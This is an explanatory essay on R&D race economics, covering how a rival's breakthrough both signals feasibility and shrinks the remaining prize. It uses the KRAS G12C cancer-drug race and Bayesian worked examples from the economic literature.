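# When a rival's success shows that a problem can be solved: feasibility signals in R&amp;D races and frontier AI

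## What a rival's breakthrough tells a firm that is behind

An R&D race is a contest in which several firms work on the same problem and the first to solve it takes most of the reward. When one firm succeeds, less of the reward is left for the others. But they may also learn that the problem can be solved, which was uncertain before. Whether they give up or press on depends on which effect is stronger. This question arises for drug companies, research laboratories and, more recently, the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

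One example is the search for a drug against KRAS, one of the genes whose mutations most often drive human cancers. Researchers had known of the gene for more than thirty years, and most had come to regard its protein as "undruggable" because it lacks the pockets where small-molecule drugs usually bind. In June 2019, Amgen announced the first patient results for AMG 510, a compound that attaches to a previously hidden groove on one mutant form of the protein, KRAS G12C (Amgen, 2019). The trial had only 35 patients. Of the ten lung cancer patients whom the investigators could evaluate, five had a partial response and four had stable disease.

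Mirati Therapeutics, a much smaller company, was behind Amgen in developing a drug against the same mutation. Its shares rose by as much as 43 percent that day, to a record, while Amgen's rose by at most 6.1 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Amgen May Have the Next Blockbuster Cancer Drug*. Mirati now had to decide whether to pay for further trials of a drug that would probably reach the market second, and it chose to continue. In October it presented its own patient data. MedCity News' *Mirati presents data on drug with tough to reach target* (2019) cited an analyst who put Mirati six to nine months behind Amgen and saw room in the market for both. Fierce Pharma's *BMS, Mirati's Krazati cements lead over Amgen's Lumakras with FDA approval* recounts that the gap was longer, with Amgen winning its first US approval in May 2021 and Mirati in December 2022, and that Bristol Myers Squibb then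 agreed to buy Mirati for around $4.8 billion.

The leader had pulled further ahead, and this made the laggard's owners richer. The early economic theory of R&D races does not allow for that outcome.

### Races of known difficulty

In the standard model, each firm pays a running cost, c, for as long as it works. Success comes at random, at a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that a firm still working succeeds. If λ is 0.5 a year, a firm waits two years on average. The first to succeed takes a prize, P. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled an early version of this race, in which only the first innovator receives a known and perpetual flow of rewards. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation A Reformulation*, restate his conclusion that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let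 firms vary their effort over time and added a smaller payoff for imitators. She lists uncertainty about feasibility among the things a firm must weigh, but the firms in her model all agree on one probability distribution for success, and nothing a rival does can change their beliefs about it.

That last feature makes a rival's success bad news for the firm that is behind. Suppose two firms work at a fixed pace with a prize P = 100, a success rate λ = 0.5 a year, a cost c = 15 a year and no discounting. Each firm expects to gain λP − c = 35 a year for as long as the race lasts. If a firm were alone in the race, its position would be worth (λP − c)/λ = 70. With a rival, the race lasts half as long on average, so the position is worth (λP − c)/(2λ) = 35. If the rival then wins the whole prize, the laggard's position is worth nothing and it should stop at once.

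The rival's success still lowers the value of the laggard's position if half the prize remains for whoever comes second. The position is then worth 45 before the success, since second place now pays too, and 20 after it. It holds its value, at 70, only if the success leaves the whole prize available. The value cannot rise, because the laggard already knew λ and has learned nothing about its own chances.

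In these races, though, a firm's past work has no effect on its chance of success today, so no firm is ahead until one has won. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), therefore let that chance, the hazard rate, rise with experience. They assumed that the research would be profitable for one firm but not for two if both stayed in to the end. Any head start, however small, then makes the second firm drop out immediately, which they call ε-preemption.

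In this argument, the follower quits at the start because both firms can foresee that it would have to quit later. They gain experience at the same rate, so the firm that started first will be the first to reach the level at which staying in is profitable even against an active rival. From then on it will not leave, and the follower, which would still be making a loss, must. The follower therefore has nothing to gain by spending money until that date. It quits even though discovery is partly luck and it might have won, because a fair chance of winning is not enough if it can never become the favourite.

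A follower stays in the race because it might leapfrog the leader, and Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways this can happen. The first is research in stages. If a preliminary invention has to come before the final one, a firm with less experience can get lucky in the first stage and take the lead, sometimes by enough that the other firm leaves. The second is delay in observing rivals. In their second example, firms can advance one or two steps per period, with two steps more than twice as expensive as one, and each firm sees only its rival's progress up to the previous period. A follower two or more steps behind drops out. A follower one step behind, if the finish is not too far off, randomises between quitting and taking two steps, because the leader may have chosen the cheaper pace before it could see the follower speed up. As the delay shrinks towards zero, this chance disappears and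 ε-preemption returns.

Leapfrogging explains why a laggard might survive a rival's progress, but not why it would welcome that progress. In the two-stage version, a rival's completion of the first stage is bad news for a firm that has not completed it, and the only question is whether the news is bad enough to make that firm leave the race.

There is evidence that followers often do better than these models allow. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) cites several empirical studies in which the firm behind tried to catch up, and gives the example of the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which sped up sharply and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the private company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. The paper's own model has no uncertainty about how difficult the problem is, yet the follower eventually works harder than the leader. This happens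 because a firm's past knowledge keeps contributing to its chance of discovery, so a firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off. A firm that works harder after a rival's advance may therefore be doing so because it has less accumulated knowledge, not because it has learned that the problem is easier than it thought. Any test of the idea that success encourages rivals has to account for this explanation.

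### The assumption that Choi dropped

All of these models assume that everyone knows how hard the problem is. The hazard rate is known, even though the date of discovery is uncertain. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) drops this assumption. The firms in its model do not know the true hazard rate, and they learn about it partly by watching each other.

A rival's success at an intermediate stage has two opposite effects on the laggard. It leaves the laggard further behind and less likely to win, as in the older models. It also suggests that the project is not so hard, or, in Choi's phrase, "If you can do that, why not me?" Choi notes that existing models had ignored this second effect. From here on, the *lost-prize effect* means the fall in what a laggard can expect to win, and the *feasibility signal* means the rise in its belief that it can succeed.

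A firm can learn from a rival's success only if their projects have something in common. Jansen (1999), in *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, calls this learning the informational effect, as distinct from the strategic effect. He says it requires the properties of the project to be the same across the industry, so that good news for one firm is good news for its rivals. He thinks such learning matters for fundamental innovations and can be ignored for marginal improvements to existing products. His example, taken from Choi, is IBM's 1986 breakthrough in superconductivity, after which other researchers rushed into the field. His distinction seems right as a rough guide. A firm already knows that a slightly lighter laptop is possible, but it may not know that a drug can work against a target that has resisted chemists for three decades until a rival makes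 one.

### Worse off, yet harder to drive out

A single success by a rival can leave the laggard worse off and also make it more willing to continue. People tend to conflate these two effects.

This example uses the earlier figures and assumes that the race moves in yearly steps. A laggard is waiting for the result of a rival's trial. Each year of work costs the laggard 15 and, if the project is feasible, gives it a one-in-two chance of success. If the rival's success proves that the project is feasible, and the laggard can still win half of the prize of 100, another year of work brings in 25 on average for a cost of 15. That remains true however many years fail, so the laggard never has a reason to quit, and its position is worth 20.

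Now suppose that the rival fails and leaves the field, and that the laggard still puts the chance of feasibility at 80 percent. The laggard can now win the whole prize, and its position is worth about 40, twice as much. But each year without success lowers its estimate, first to 67 percent, then to 50, 33 and 20. At 20 percent, another year would bring in only 10 on average, less than it costs, so the laggard gives up after four years.

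The rival's success has thus halved the value of the laggard's position and removed the point at which the laggard would have quit. The laggard is more willing to continue in the sense that it will put up with more disappointment before it stops. But if it could pay for extra speed, it would have less reason to do so, because the first year of work nets 10 on average after the success and 25 after the failure.

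In races of known difficulty, too, a firm's position can get worse while its incentive to work grows, because effort depends on the difference between winning and not winning. Reinganum found that, under perfect patent protection, more rivals make each firm work harder, although every added rival is one more firm that may take the prize. When imitators also earn a reward, more rivals can make each firm work less.

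The jump in Mirati's shares suggests that investors thought Amgen's success left the company better off overall. It is little evidence of whether Mirati became more willing to continue, since Mirati was already developing its drug and might well have gone on after a weaker result from Amgen. A firm that quits after a rival's success may also have unrelated reasons. Eli Lilly abandoned its own KRAS G12C drug in 2020, a year after Amgen's announcement, but a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the reason was unexpected toxicity in patients (*Eli Lilly crashes out of KRAS race*). Lilly later came back with a different molecule and has promised the first randomised phase 3 results for the first half of 2027 (*New data on Lilly's investigational treatment olomorasib at ESMO 2026*, 2026).

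### The order of judgement

What a lagging firm learns from a rival's success helps predict what it will do. It learns more when its approach is closer to the leader's and when there was more doubt beforehand that the approach could work. Amgen's result showed that a molecule could reach KRAS G12C in patients and shrink their tumours, which was almost exactly what Mirati was attempting. The result did not show that every such molecule would be safe, as Lilly found.

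A firm that is behind also has to judge what it can still win, which depends on the market as much as on the leader. Novartis stopped developing its KRAS G12C drug in July 2024. Its stated reason was to prioritise other programmes, but Oncology Pipeline's *Novartis drops out of KRAS* describes a company whose rivals had left it little room to compete. Novartis was testing its drug against docetaxel, an older chemotherapy, when Amgen's and Mirati's drugs were already on the market, and it had enrolled only 95 of a planned 360 patients. It also had no compound of its own readily available to combine with the drug.

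Roche was late too, and chose to test its drug directly against the two leaders. HealthDay's *ESMO* (2026) reports that the median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 9.8 months on Roche's drug and 5.7 months on the earlier ones, in an open-label trial that Roche funded. The leaders had not gained much from their head start. Fierce Biotech's *Roche orchestrates phase 3 KRAS lung cancer win over Amgen, BMS* puts their 2025 sales at $363 million and $205 million. Where a better product can displace the first one, much of the prize may still be available after the leader succeeds.

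The stage at which a rival succeeds matters because an intermediate success puts the rival ahead but does not yet win it the market. Amgen's 2019 announcement concerned an early trial, almost two years before approval, so Mirati could still hope to overtake it. Mirati would have learned more about feasibility from an approval, but would have had less left to gain.

Finally, a firm that is behind cannot assume that nobody has succeeded just because it has heard nothing. Amgen presented its data at a large medical conference, but other firms may not disclose theirs. As Jansen points out, a firm that expects good news to attract rivals has a reason to keep quiet, while one that expects it to deter them has a reason to announce success, even falsely. Choi offers the motive to keep quiet as a possible explanation of why firms sometimes shelve innovations.

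## Estimating how much the breakthrough reveals

When a rival succeeds, a laggard becomes more confident that the problem can be solved. The increase starts from the laggard's confidence just before the success, which is usually lower than it was at the start of the race because each month without a success is slight evidence that the problem can't be solved.

### Belief while nobody succeeds

Suppose that n firms are working on the same approach. If the approach is feasible, each firm succeeds at the hazard rate λ. If it is not, no firm ever will. The firms start with a belief p₀ that it is feasible. The chance that all of them are still empty-handed after t years is then e^(−nλt) if the approach is feasible, and 1 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these into

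p(t) = p₀·e^(−nλt) / (p₀·e^(−nλt) + 1 − p₀).

Suppose two firms each have a hazard rate of 0.5 a year and start with a belief of 0.5 that the problem can be solved. After two years without success, e^(−nλt) is e^(−2), or about 0.135, so their belief has fallen to 0.135/1.135, or about 0.12. A firm working alone for the same two years would still put the chance at about 0.27.

The rule is simpler in odds, the chance that the approach works divided by the chance that it does not. Silence multiplies the odds by e^(−nλt). *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) uses this form for a race between two firms and points out that belief decays twice as fast as with one firm, because two failures are stronger evidence against the approach than one.

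A firm in a winner-take-all race should stop once pλP, the rate at which it expects to earn the prize, falls to the running cost c. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 15 a year, that happens when its belief p falls to 0.3. A lone firm that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.3 after about twenty months, and two firms reach it after about ten. No firm would still be working when belief reached 0.12 unless the prize were worth more than about 250. If firms persist for two years without a breakthrough, an observer can therefore infer that they started with a belief above 0.5 or expect a prize above 100.

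The analysis so far holds the pace of work fixed. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) let each firm choose how much to spend as the race goes on. In their model, firms become more pessimistic as time passes without success. The return on extra effort is the prize multiplied by the extra chance of winning it, and that chance shrinks as firms grow more pessimistic. They first cut their spending, then leave if no level of spending is worthwhile any longer.

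Malueg and Tsutsui also find that adding rivals has an ambiguous effect. For a given belief that the problem can be solved, more rivals tend to make each firm spend more, much as in Reinganum's race of known difficulty. But the number of firms also changes how quickly that belief falls. With the figures above, a year without a success lowers it from 0.5 to 0.27 with two firms and to 0.08 with five. A firm in the more crowded race might spend more in the first months and less later, so Malueg and Tsutsui cannot rank spending paths by the number of firms.

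A laggard deciding how discouraged to be should therefore consider how many teams have been trying and how well funded they are, as well as how long they have gone without reporting success. Two years without a reported success is nearly conclusive evidence against an approach if ten well-funded teams have been trying it, but weak evidence if only one small team has.

### A success with the same approach

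If an approach is feasible either for all firms or for none, a single success proves that it is feasible, and belief in its feasibility rises to 1. A failed attempt only lowers that belief by a step. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) follows most of the literature in treating a success as conclusive.

The longer the two firms go without a success, the more a success raises their belief that the problem can be solved. A success on the first day would have raised it from 0.5 to 1, and a success after two years raises it from 0.12 to 1. But the late success is also much less likely. The firms expect successes at a combined rate of 0.5 a year when their belief is 0.5, and 0.12 a year when it is 0.12. Before the event, the chance of a jump multiplied by its size exactly equals the amount by which belief falls when nothing happens. So although a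 rival's success would greatly encourage a firm, the firm can't expect to become more optimistic on average, because it is slightly discouraged for as long as its rivals don't succeed.

Even at a belief of 1, the laggard in this example still has two years to wait on average.

That conclusion assumes that the firms knew λ and doubted only whether the approach could work at all. Often they are also unsure how fast it works. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, give a worked example in which the common part of the hazard rate can be any positive number and the firms' beliefs about it follow a gamma distribution. Without the private signals in their model, the expected hazard rate is a fraction whose numerator rises by one with each success and whose denominator rises by one with each year of work by any firm. Suppose the fraction starts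 at 1/2, or 0.5 a year. If two firms work for two years without success, they add four firm-years, and the estimate falls to 1/6, about 0.17. A success then raises it to 2/6, about 0.33.

So the success doubles the laggard's estimate but still leaves it below where it began. When the doubt was only about feasibility, the same success raised the expected rate about eightfold, from 0.06 to 0.5. How much a laggard learns therefore depends on what kind of doubt it had. With KRAS, the doubt was mostly about feasibility, and one working compound could remove it. A firm that always thought a problem could be solved, but only slowly, learns less from a rival that solved it slowly.

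### A success with a different approach

Awaya and Krishna note that in most of these models, including Choi's, feasibility is perfectly correlated across firms, and that in a 2018 model by Wong it is independent, so neither firm can learn from the other. Most real laggards are somewhere in between, because firms seldom do exactly the same thing.

Suppose that a laggard gives its own approach a 20 percent chance of working. A rival then succeeds with a related one. The laggard judges that this success was 50 percent likely if its own approach works and 10 percent likely if it does not. By Bayes' rule its new belief is

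0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56.

The size of this update depends on the ratio of 50 to 10, not on either number alone. The rival's success was five times as likely if the laggard's approach works as if it doesn't, so the laggard multiplies its odds by five, from 1 to 4 up to 5 to 4. If the rival had failed, the laggard's belief would have fallen from 0.20 to 0.12, a smaller change because the laggard more or less expected failure.

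The table gives the laggard's new belief for other starting points and other ratios.

| Belief before | Success twice as likely if the laggard's approach works | Five times as likely | Twenty times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A firm that starts out more sceptical can raise its estimate less in response to the same evidence. With a likelihood ratio of five, a firm that starts at a probability of 0.20 gains 36 percentage points, while a firm that starts at 0.05 gains only 16 and still thinks failure far more likely. A deeply sceptical firm changes its mind at once only when the evidence is conclusive.

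The ratio can also be below one. *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) studies two firms whose prospects may be positively or negatively correlated. Its examples are drug companies working on related molecules and firms drilling neighbouring oil tracts, where one would expect good news for one firm to be good news for the other. If the correlation is negative, a rival's success lowers the laggard's belief in its own project, and the rival's public lack of success makes that belief fall more slowly than it would if the laggard worked alone. The prospects of two drugs based on incompatible theories of the same disease might be negatively correlated. If one drug cures patients, the firm developing the other should be less confident that its own will work, even before it considers lost sales.

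### What makes the evidence strong or weak

A laggard has to estimate the 50 and the 10 percent itself. One way is to split its project into the part it shares with the leader and the part it does not. Suppose a drug's success depends on whether any molecule can reach the target, which the laggard puts at 40 percent, and whether the laggard's own molecule is safe, which it puts at 50 percent. If the two are independent, the laggard's chance of success is 20 percent. The leader's success raises the shared part to 100 percent but does not change the unshared part, so the laggard's chance rises only to 50 percent. Eli Lilly's first KRAS drug failed on the unshared part, the safety of its own molecule.

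The same exercise applies to inputs, since a laggard may be using the leader's approach without the leader's data, equipment or supplier. If the success depended on an instrument that anyone can buy, it is good evidence for the whole field. A success that depended on samples only the leader owns shows the laggard that somebody can solve the problem, but not that the laggard can solve it with the approaches open to it.

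The leader may also have succeeded because it is better at research. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, each firm's hazard rate is the sum of the project's promise, which is unknown and common to all firms, and the firm's own research efficiency, which every firm knows. Suppose the leader's special skill alone would bring success at a rate of 0.5 a year, and a promising project would add another 0.5. An early success is then only twice as likely if the project is promising. A laggard without that skill that initially saw a 20 percent chance that the project was promising should raise its estimate to 33 percent. If the leader had no special skill, the same success would prove that the project is promising.

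A breakthrough is similarly weaker evidence that others can succeed if luck led the leader to a method they cannot repeat. Luck matters less if it affected only the timing. A firm that succeeds years earlier than expected has still shown that the problem can be solved, but a laggard would be unwise to assume that it will be as quick.

The laggard should count the earlier failures that used the method that has now succeeded. Most of the earlier failures against KRAS did not involve the groove that Amgen used, so they were a reason to doubt the target but only a weak reason to doubt that method. The count is also likely to be incomplete. Akcigit and Liu (2011), in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, observe that firms do not reveal their dead ends, because they benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction. A laggard that knows only of the published failures will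 overestimate how promising a path is when it looks untried.

Finally, the laggard has usually heard only a claim of success, which may be false. For the two firms whose belief has fallen to 0.12, we can assume that the rival has a 40 percent chance of succeeding in the coming year if the approach is feasible, and that a rival without a success has a 5 percent chance of claiming one anyway. The laggard then has a 43 percent chance of hearing a claim if the approach is feasible and a 5 percent chance if it is not. Hearing one raises its belief to about 0.54, whereas a verified success would raise it to 1. The same unverified claim could raise the belief of a laggard that started at 0.5 to 0.90.

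A long record of failure thus makes a true success more informative but a reported one harder to believe. A laggard in such a field may benefit from spending resources to check the claim before acting on it, especially given the motive for false announcements that Jansen noted.

### Rivals that stay and rivals that leave

Between successes, a firm can still watch whether its rivals keep going. A rival with private evidence about the project, such as early test results, will act on it, so its decisions reveal some of that evidence.

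In the race that Moscarini and Squintani study, two firms each start with a private signal of the project's promise. After that, each sees only whether a prize has arrived and whether the other firm is still in the race. Moscarini and Squintani assume that a firm that leaves cannot return, reasoning that it has dismissed its research team. The better a firm's private signal, the longer it stays.

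A firm that sees its rival stay in an R&D race can infer that the rival's signal was good enough to keep it there. This makes the project look more promising and encourages the firm to stay longer too. The rival's optimism does not stop the firm from succeeding first, because discoveries come to each firm independently. In a war of attrition, by contrast, where firms simply try to outlast each other, a rival's persistence is bad news because the firm with the better signal will eventually win. Some firms with middling signals will enter an R&D race only if they see the rival enter.

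When a rival leaves, the remaining firm learns that it has been too optimistic. In a simple example, signals run from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and a firm with a signal of 5 or less would have left by now. A firm whose rival is still working knows that the rival's signal is between 6 and 10, and it assumes the average, 8. If the rival now quits, its signal must have been 6, the lowest still possible. If the remaining firm was already close to quitting when it assumed an 8, it will not continue on a 6, so it leaves at once and regrets not having left sooner. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

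The opposite problem is the quitter's curse. A firm with a poor signal leaves the race early, sees its rival stay, and realises too late to re-enter that the rival had much better evidence than it had supposed.

Outsiders can look for signs of the survivor's curse in when firms quit. If all evidence were public, firms with different costs would quit at different times, with the less efficient one going first. When dissimilar firms abandon a line of research almost together, each may have been staying in partly because it presumed the others were optimistic. Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computers that teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the European programme ESPRIT pursued in the 1980s and gave up by the early 1990s. The case fits their account but is weak evidence for it, because the few machines the teams built did not sell, and such public bad news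 would also have made everyone quit at about the same time.

When a rival quits, other firms can infer exactly what it believed, but while it stays, they can infer only a minimum level of optimism and can't tell whether it has already succeeded and is hiding it. Moscarini and Squintani (2003), in an early draft of the same paper, explain that pessimists reveal their views by giving up, while optimists have a strong incentive to conceal theirs because disclosure would attract competitors. A laggard that learns mainly from other firms' actions will therefore learn more of the bad news than of the good.

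### Why the better-informed firm can lose

Awaya and Krishna show that a firm with better private evidence can do worse than its rival. In their model, an established firm and a startup compete in a winner-take-all race. They have the same costs and ability, and the prize is worth the same to both. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, about whether the innovation is feasible, and the established firm's signal is more often right. Each sees immediately if the other leaves, and a firm that leaves cannot return.

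Their formulas can be applied to the earlier figures, with a prize of 100, a cost of 15 and a hazard rate of 0.5. Suppose the innovation has a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and the established firm's signal is right 65 percent of the time and the startup's 60 percent. An established firm with a bad signal initially sees a 35 percent chance that the innovation is feasible, just above the 30 percent at which it should quit, so it leaves after less than three months.

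By then, the belief of a startup with a good signal that the problem can be solved has fallen from 60 to about 54 percent, and the startup now learns what the established firm knew. If the established firm leaves, the startup's belief drops to 39 percent, which is still high enough for it to continue alone until just over a year into the race. If the established firm stays, the startup's belief rises to 69 percent, compared with 100 percent if the firm had succeeded.

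The established firm could also wait and learn from the startup, but if its own signal is bad, waiting would cost money without changing its decision, so it leaves early. If it stayed, its decision would encourage even a startup with a bad signal to stay until about thirteen months had passed. By then, so much work would have failed that an established firm with a bad signal should quit even if it learned that the startup's signal was good.

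When the established firm's signal is bad and the startup's is good, the startup alone keeps working. In every other combination of signals, the two firms quit at the same time and have equal chances of winning. So the startup has the advantage overall, and on these figures it wins about 17 races in 100 and the established firm about 14. In the remaining races neither firm succeeds, either because the innovation is infeasible or because both firms give up.

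Each firm's expected profit still rises with the quality of its own signal, so a firm should not prefer to know less. The startup's advantage also disappears if its signal is worthless, because then it has no independent reason to continue after the established firm has left. The established firm is at a disadvantage because it gains less from watching a poorly informed rival than the rival gains from watching it. Awaya and Krishna test this explanation by making exits invisible, so that neither firm can learn from the other, and find that the better-informed firm then earns more. They also prove that when the established firm's information is much better than the startup's, the outcome described earlier is the only equilibrium outcome of the race with visible exits. When the firms' information is close in quality, as in the figures above, there may be others.

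They offer the result as one reason why so many innovations come from startups, but there are strong competing explanations for what happens in real industries. They cite one from Igami, who studied disk-drive makers and attributed about 60 percent of the turnover among firms to the fact that an established firm gains less from a new product that replaces its own.

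## Weighing the two effects when the rival has finished

A laggard that has updated its belief after a rival's success must still decide whether to continue. The published models offer little direct help. As Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022) point out in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, the first success ends the game in a winner-take-all race such as Awaya and Krishna's, so nobody can use what it reveals. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) also end their model at the first success, although their firms start out unsure whether success is feasible. The rule that follows is therefore an illustration built on the simple race used so far, not a result from the literature.

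### The break-even share

Let V be the whole prize (P in the earlier examples) and p the laggard's belief just before the rival succeeds. The laggard's yearly return on its work is pλV and, as before, continuing pays if that exceeds the running cost:

pλV > c.

When the rival succeeds, the laggard's belief rises to p′, but only a fraction s of the prize is still open to it. This fraction is the surviving share. Continuing now pays if

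p′λsV > c.

Since λ, V and c are the same in both conditions, the return on work has risen if p′s is greater than p, or

s > p/p′.

The feasibility signal and the lost-prize effect cancel out when the share of the prize that survives equals p/p′, the break-even share. If the success proves that the problem can be solved, p′ is 1 and the break-even share is the old belief, p. A laggard that had put the chance of feasibility at 15 percent then gains if more than 15 percent of the prize survives, while one that had put it at 60 percent needs more than 60 percent. The more sceptical laggard has a lower threshold because it expected to win less of the prize in the first place.

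The table applies the rule to a conclusive success, with V = 100, λ = 0.5 and a running cost of 10 a year.

| Belief before | Surviving share | Yearly return before | Yearly return after | The laggard's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 7.5 | 20 | Would have quit, now continues |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 30 | 20 | Continues, with less to gain |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 5 | 7.5 | Would have quit, still quits |
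| 0.60 | 0.15 | 30 | 7.5 | Would have continued, now quits |

With a surviving share of 0.40, the success encourages the laggard that started at 0.15 and discourages the one that started at 0.60, but both continue. With a surviving share of 0.15, every laggard quits, although all of them now know that the problem can be solved. For the one that started at 0.10, the signal outweighed the lost prize, so its return rose, but not by enough to cover its costs.

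The break-even share therefore determines only whether the return on work rises or falls. The laggard continues if the new return covers the cost, and after a conclusive success its old belief no longer affects that decision. On these figures, any laggard should continue if the surviving share is above 0.20 and stop if it is below. The old belief determines whose plans change. A share above 0.20 keeps in laggards who were about to quit because their belief was below 0.20, and a share below 0.20 drives out those who were going to continue because their belief was above it.

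If the rival's success is not conclusive, it can encourage a sceptical laggard and still give it no reason to continue. In the earlier example of a rival using a related approach, the evidence multiplied the laggard's odds by five. That would raise a laggard's belief from 0.05 to 0.21, so the break-even share would be only 0.24. But at that belief, the laggard would cover its costs only if at least 96 percent of the prize remained.

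### The hope of coming second

The condition for staying in the race before the rival succeeds omits the chance of finishing second, which a firm still has if it is working when its rival wins. The firm should count that chance from the start.

After a conclusive success, the laggard needs 1/λ years on average to finish, spends c/λ and receives sV. It can also stop at once, so its position is worth

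W = max(0, sV − c/λ).

With a surviving share of 0.4, this comes to 40 − 20 = 20. Suppose that the rival works at the same rate as the laggard, that a firm which leaves can never return, and that neither firm discounts the future. At any moment the laggard is then as likely to win V as to see its rival win and be left with W. It should stay if

pλ(V + W) > c.

This lowers the belief at which the laggard quits from 0.20 to about 0.17. With a belief of 0.15, the laggard would still leave, because staying brings in 9 a year and costs 10. If the rival succeeds just before the laggard leaves, the laggard continues. If more than about 53 percent of the prize were going to survive, the hope of second place would be enough to keep the laggard in the race even without the news.

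Counting W also shows that a laggard's position can gain value while its return on work falls. The laggard that started at 0.60 nets 20 from its own work in the next year if nobody has succeeded and 10 if the rival has. Yet its whole position is worth about 18 before the success and 20 after it, because the success removes the 40 percent chance that the project is infeasible and the laggard spends about 20 before giving up. A rise in a laggard's share price, like Mirati's, therefore doesn't rule out that the laggard has less reason to spend on speed.

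How much the prospect of second place matters depends on whether a firm can leave the race and come back. Re-entry is not free in Moscarini and Squintani's race. If it were, and the laggard could rely on its rival to keep working, the laggard would have a reason to leave early and follow later. Winning would then gain it only an extra V − W, because it could get W by waiting. It would stay only if pλ(V − W) exceeded c, which requires a belief above 0.25.

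*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) analyses this kind of free-riding without a lost-prize effect. The players all search for the same kind of success, and one player's breakthrough takes nothing from the others, so the surviving share is 1. Everyone profits from the discovery, but each player would rather let the others search, so together they search too little. In the symmetric equilibrium, the players give up at the same belief as a single player would, and adding players does not increase the total amount of searching.

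### A follower that can afford to wait

The closest published rule for followers comes from Chen and colleagues, who study two firms deciding when to enter a new market. Each firm looks privately for signs that the market is bad. Entry costs a one-off sum c, and two firms in a good market earn π a year each. A firm that sees its rival enter can infer that the rival has found no bad sign, and it follows once its belief that the market is good reaches

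p* = (λ + r)c / (π + λc).

Here λ is the rate at which a firm outside a bad market discovers that it is bad, and r is the discount rate. Suppose that entry costs 10, profits in the shared market are 5 a year, λ is 0.5 and r is 0.1. The follower then waits until its belief that the market is good reaches 0.6, although entry would be profitable on average at any belief above 0.2. It holds out for the higher belief because waiting only delays profits, and bad news may arrive before it has paid to enter. A laggard in a research race usually has to pay to keep its place, so it can't hold out for as high a belief.

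A rival's entry reveals more the later it comes, because the rival has spent longer looking for problems. If both firms start at a belief of 0.3 and one enters after six months, the other's belief rises only to 0.41, and that firm should look for bad signs for another year and a half before it follows. If the first entry comes after sixteen months, the second firm should follow at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that observers can infer the firms' motives from the gap between their entries. A short gap suggests that each firm was waiting for the other to go first, while a long gap suggests that the first firm moved early, before its entry could convince the second, to have the market to itself for a while.

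The follower's formula includes only the profit in the shared market, and not what the leader earned while it was alone, because the shared-market profit is all the follower can still get.

### What decides how much survives

Suppose a product earns 10 a year for ten years, so the whole prize is 100. A laggard that finishes two years after the leader and then splits the market equally earns 5 a year for eight years. Its total is 40, so the surviving share is 0.4. If customers' loyalty to the leader leaves the laggard only a quarter of the market, it earns 20 in total, and the surviving share falls to 0.2.

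The share also shrinks while the laggard works. With an equal split, only 20 is left six years after the leader's success, and another year of research is no longer worth its cost. A laggard that is certain the problem can be solved may therefore still need a deadline for stopping.

The leader's gain from its head start depends on how quickly customers settle on a product. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) assumes that the first company to verify a technology and mass-produce it will outsell any later one. Chen and colleagues list reasons such an advantage can persist, including brand loyalty, habit, the cost of switching and the slow spread of information about new products. In their main model, the leader's advantage ends as soon as the follower arrives, which is the most favourable case for the follower.

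Patents can reduce the surviving share to almost nothing if they cover every workable approach, or leave most of it intact if they cover only the leader's own product. Amgen and Mirati both brought drugs targeting the same mutation to market because they had different molecules. Patent law also varies by time and place. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, note that copies of patented medicines were often widely available in developing countries before the TRIPS agreement required World Trade Organization members to protect pharmaceutical inventions.

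Das and Klein's model shows why the surviving share has to be defined carefully. The first firm to succeed receives a fraction α of the payoff, between a half and the whole, and the other firm receives the rest without having to finish. If the payoff is 100 and α is 0.6, the loser gets 40 whether or not it does any more work, so it should stop. A laggard with a surviving share of 0.4 also stands to receive 40, but only if it completes its own version.

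The value of finishing is the laggard's earnings if it finishes minus its earnings if it quits. Suppose the laggard already sells an older product, which would earn another 25 if the laggard quit the race. Its new product would earn 40 but replace the old one. Finishing then adds only 15, and on the earlier figures the laggard should quit. A startup with no older product would gain the full 40, so it would continue.

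In many industries, one firm's success does not shut out the others. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (Balmaceda, 2025) gives the examples of antidepressants such as Prozac and Zoloft, Intel and AMD processors, and the COVID-19 vaccines that several firms developed on different platforms. In the paper's model, a leader's success lowers a follower's profits but gives it no information about whether its own idea is good, which isolates the lost-prize effect. Under one set of conditions, the follower is least likely to go ahead with its innovation after the leader's succeeds and most likely after the leader's turns out badly. Balmaceda describes the leader's failure as encouraging, but a follower that shared the leader's approach would have to weigh the weaker competition against bad news about its own project.

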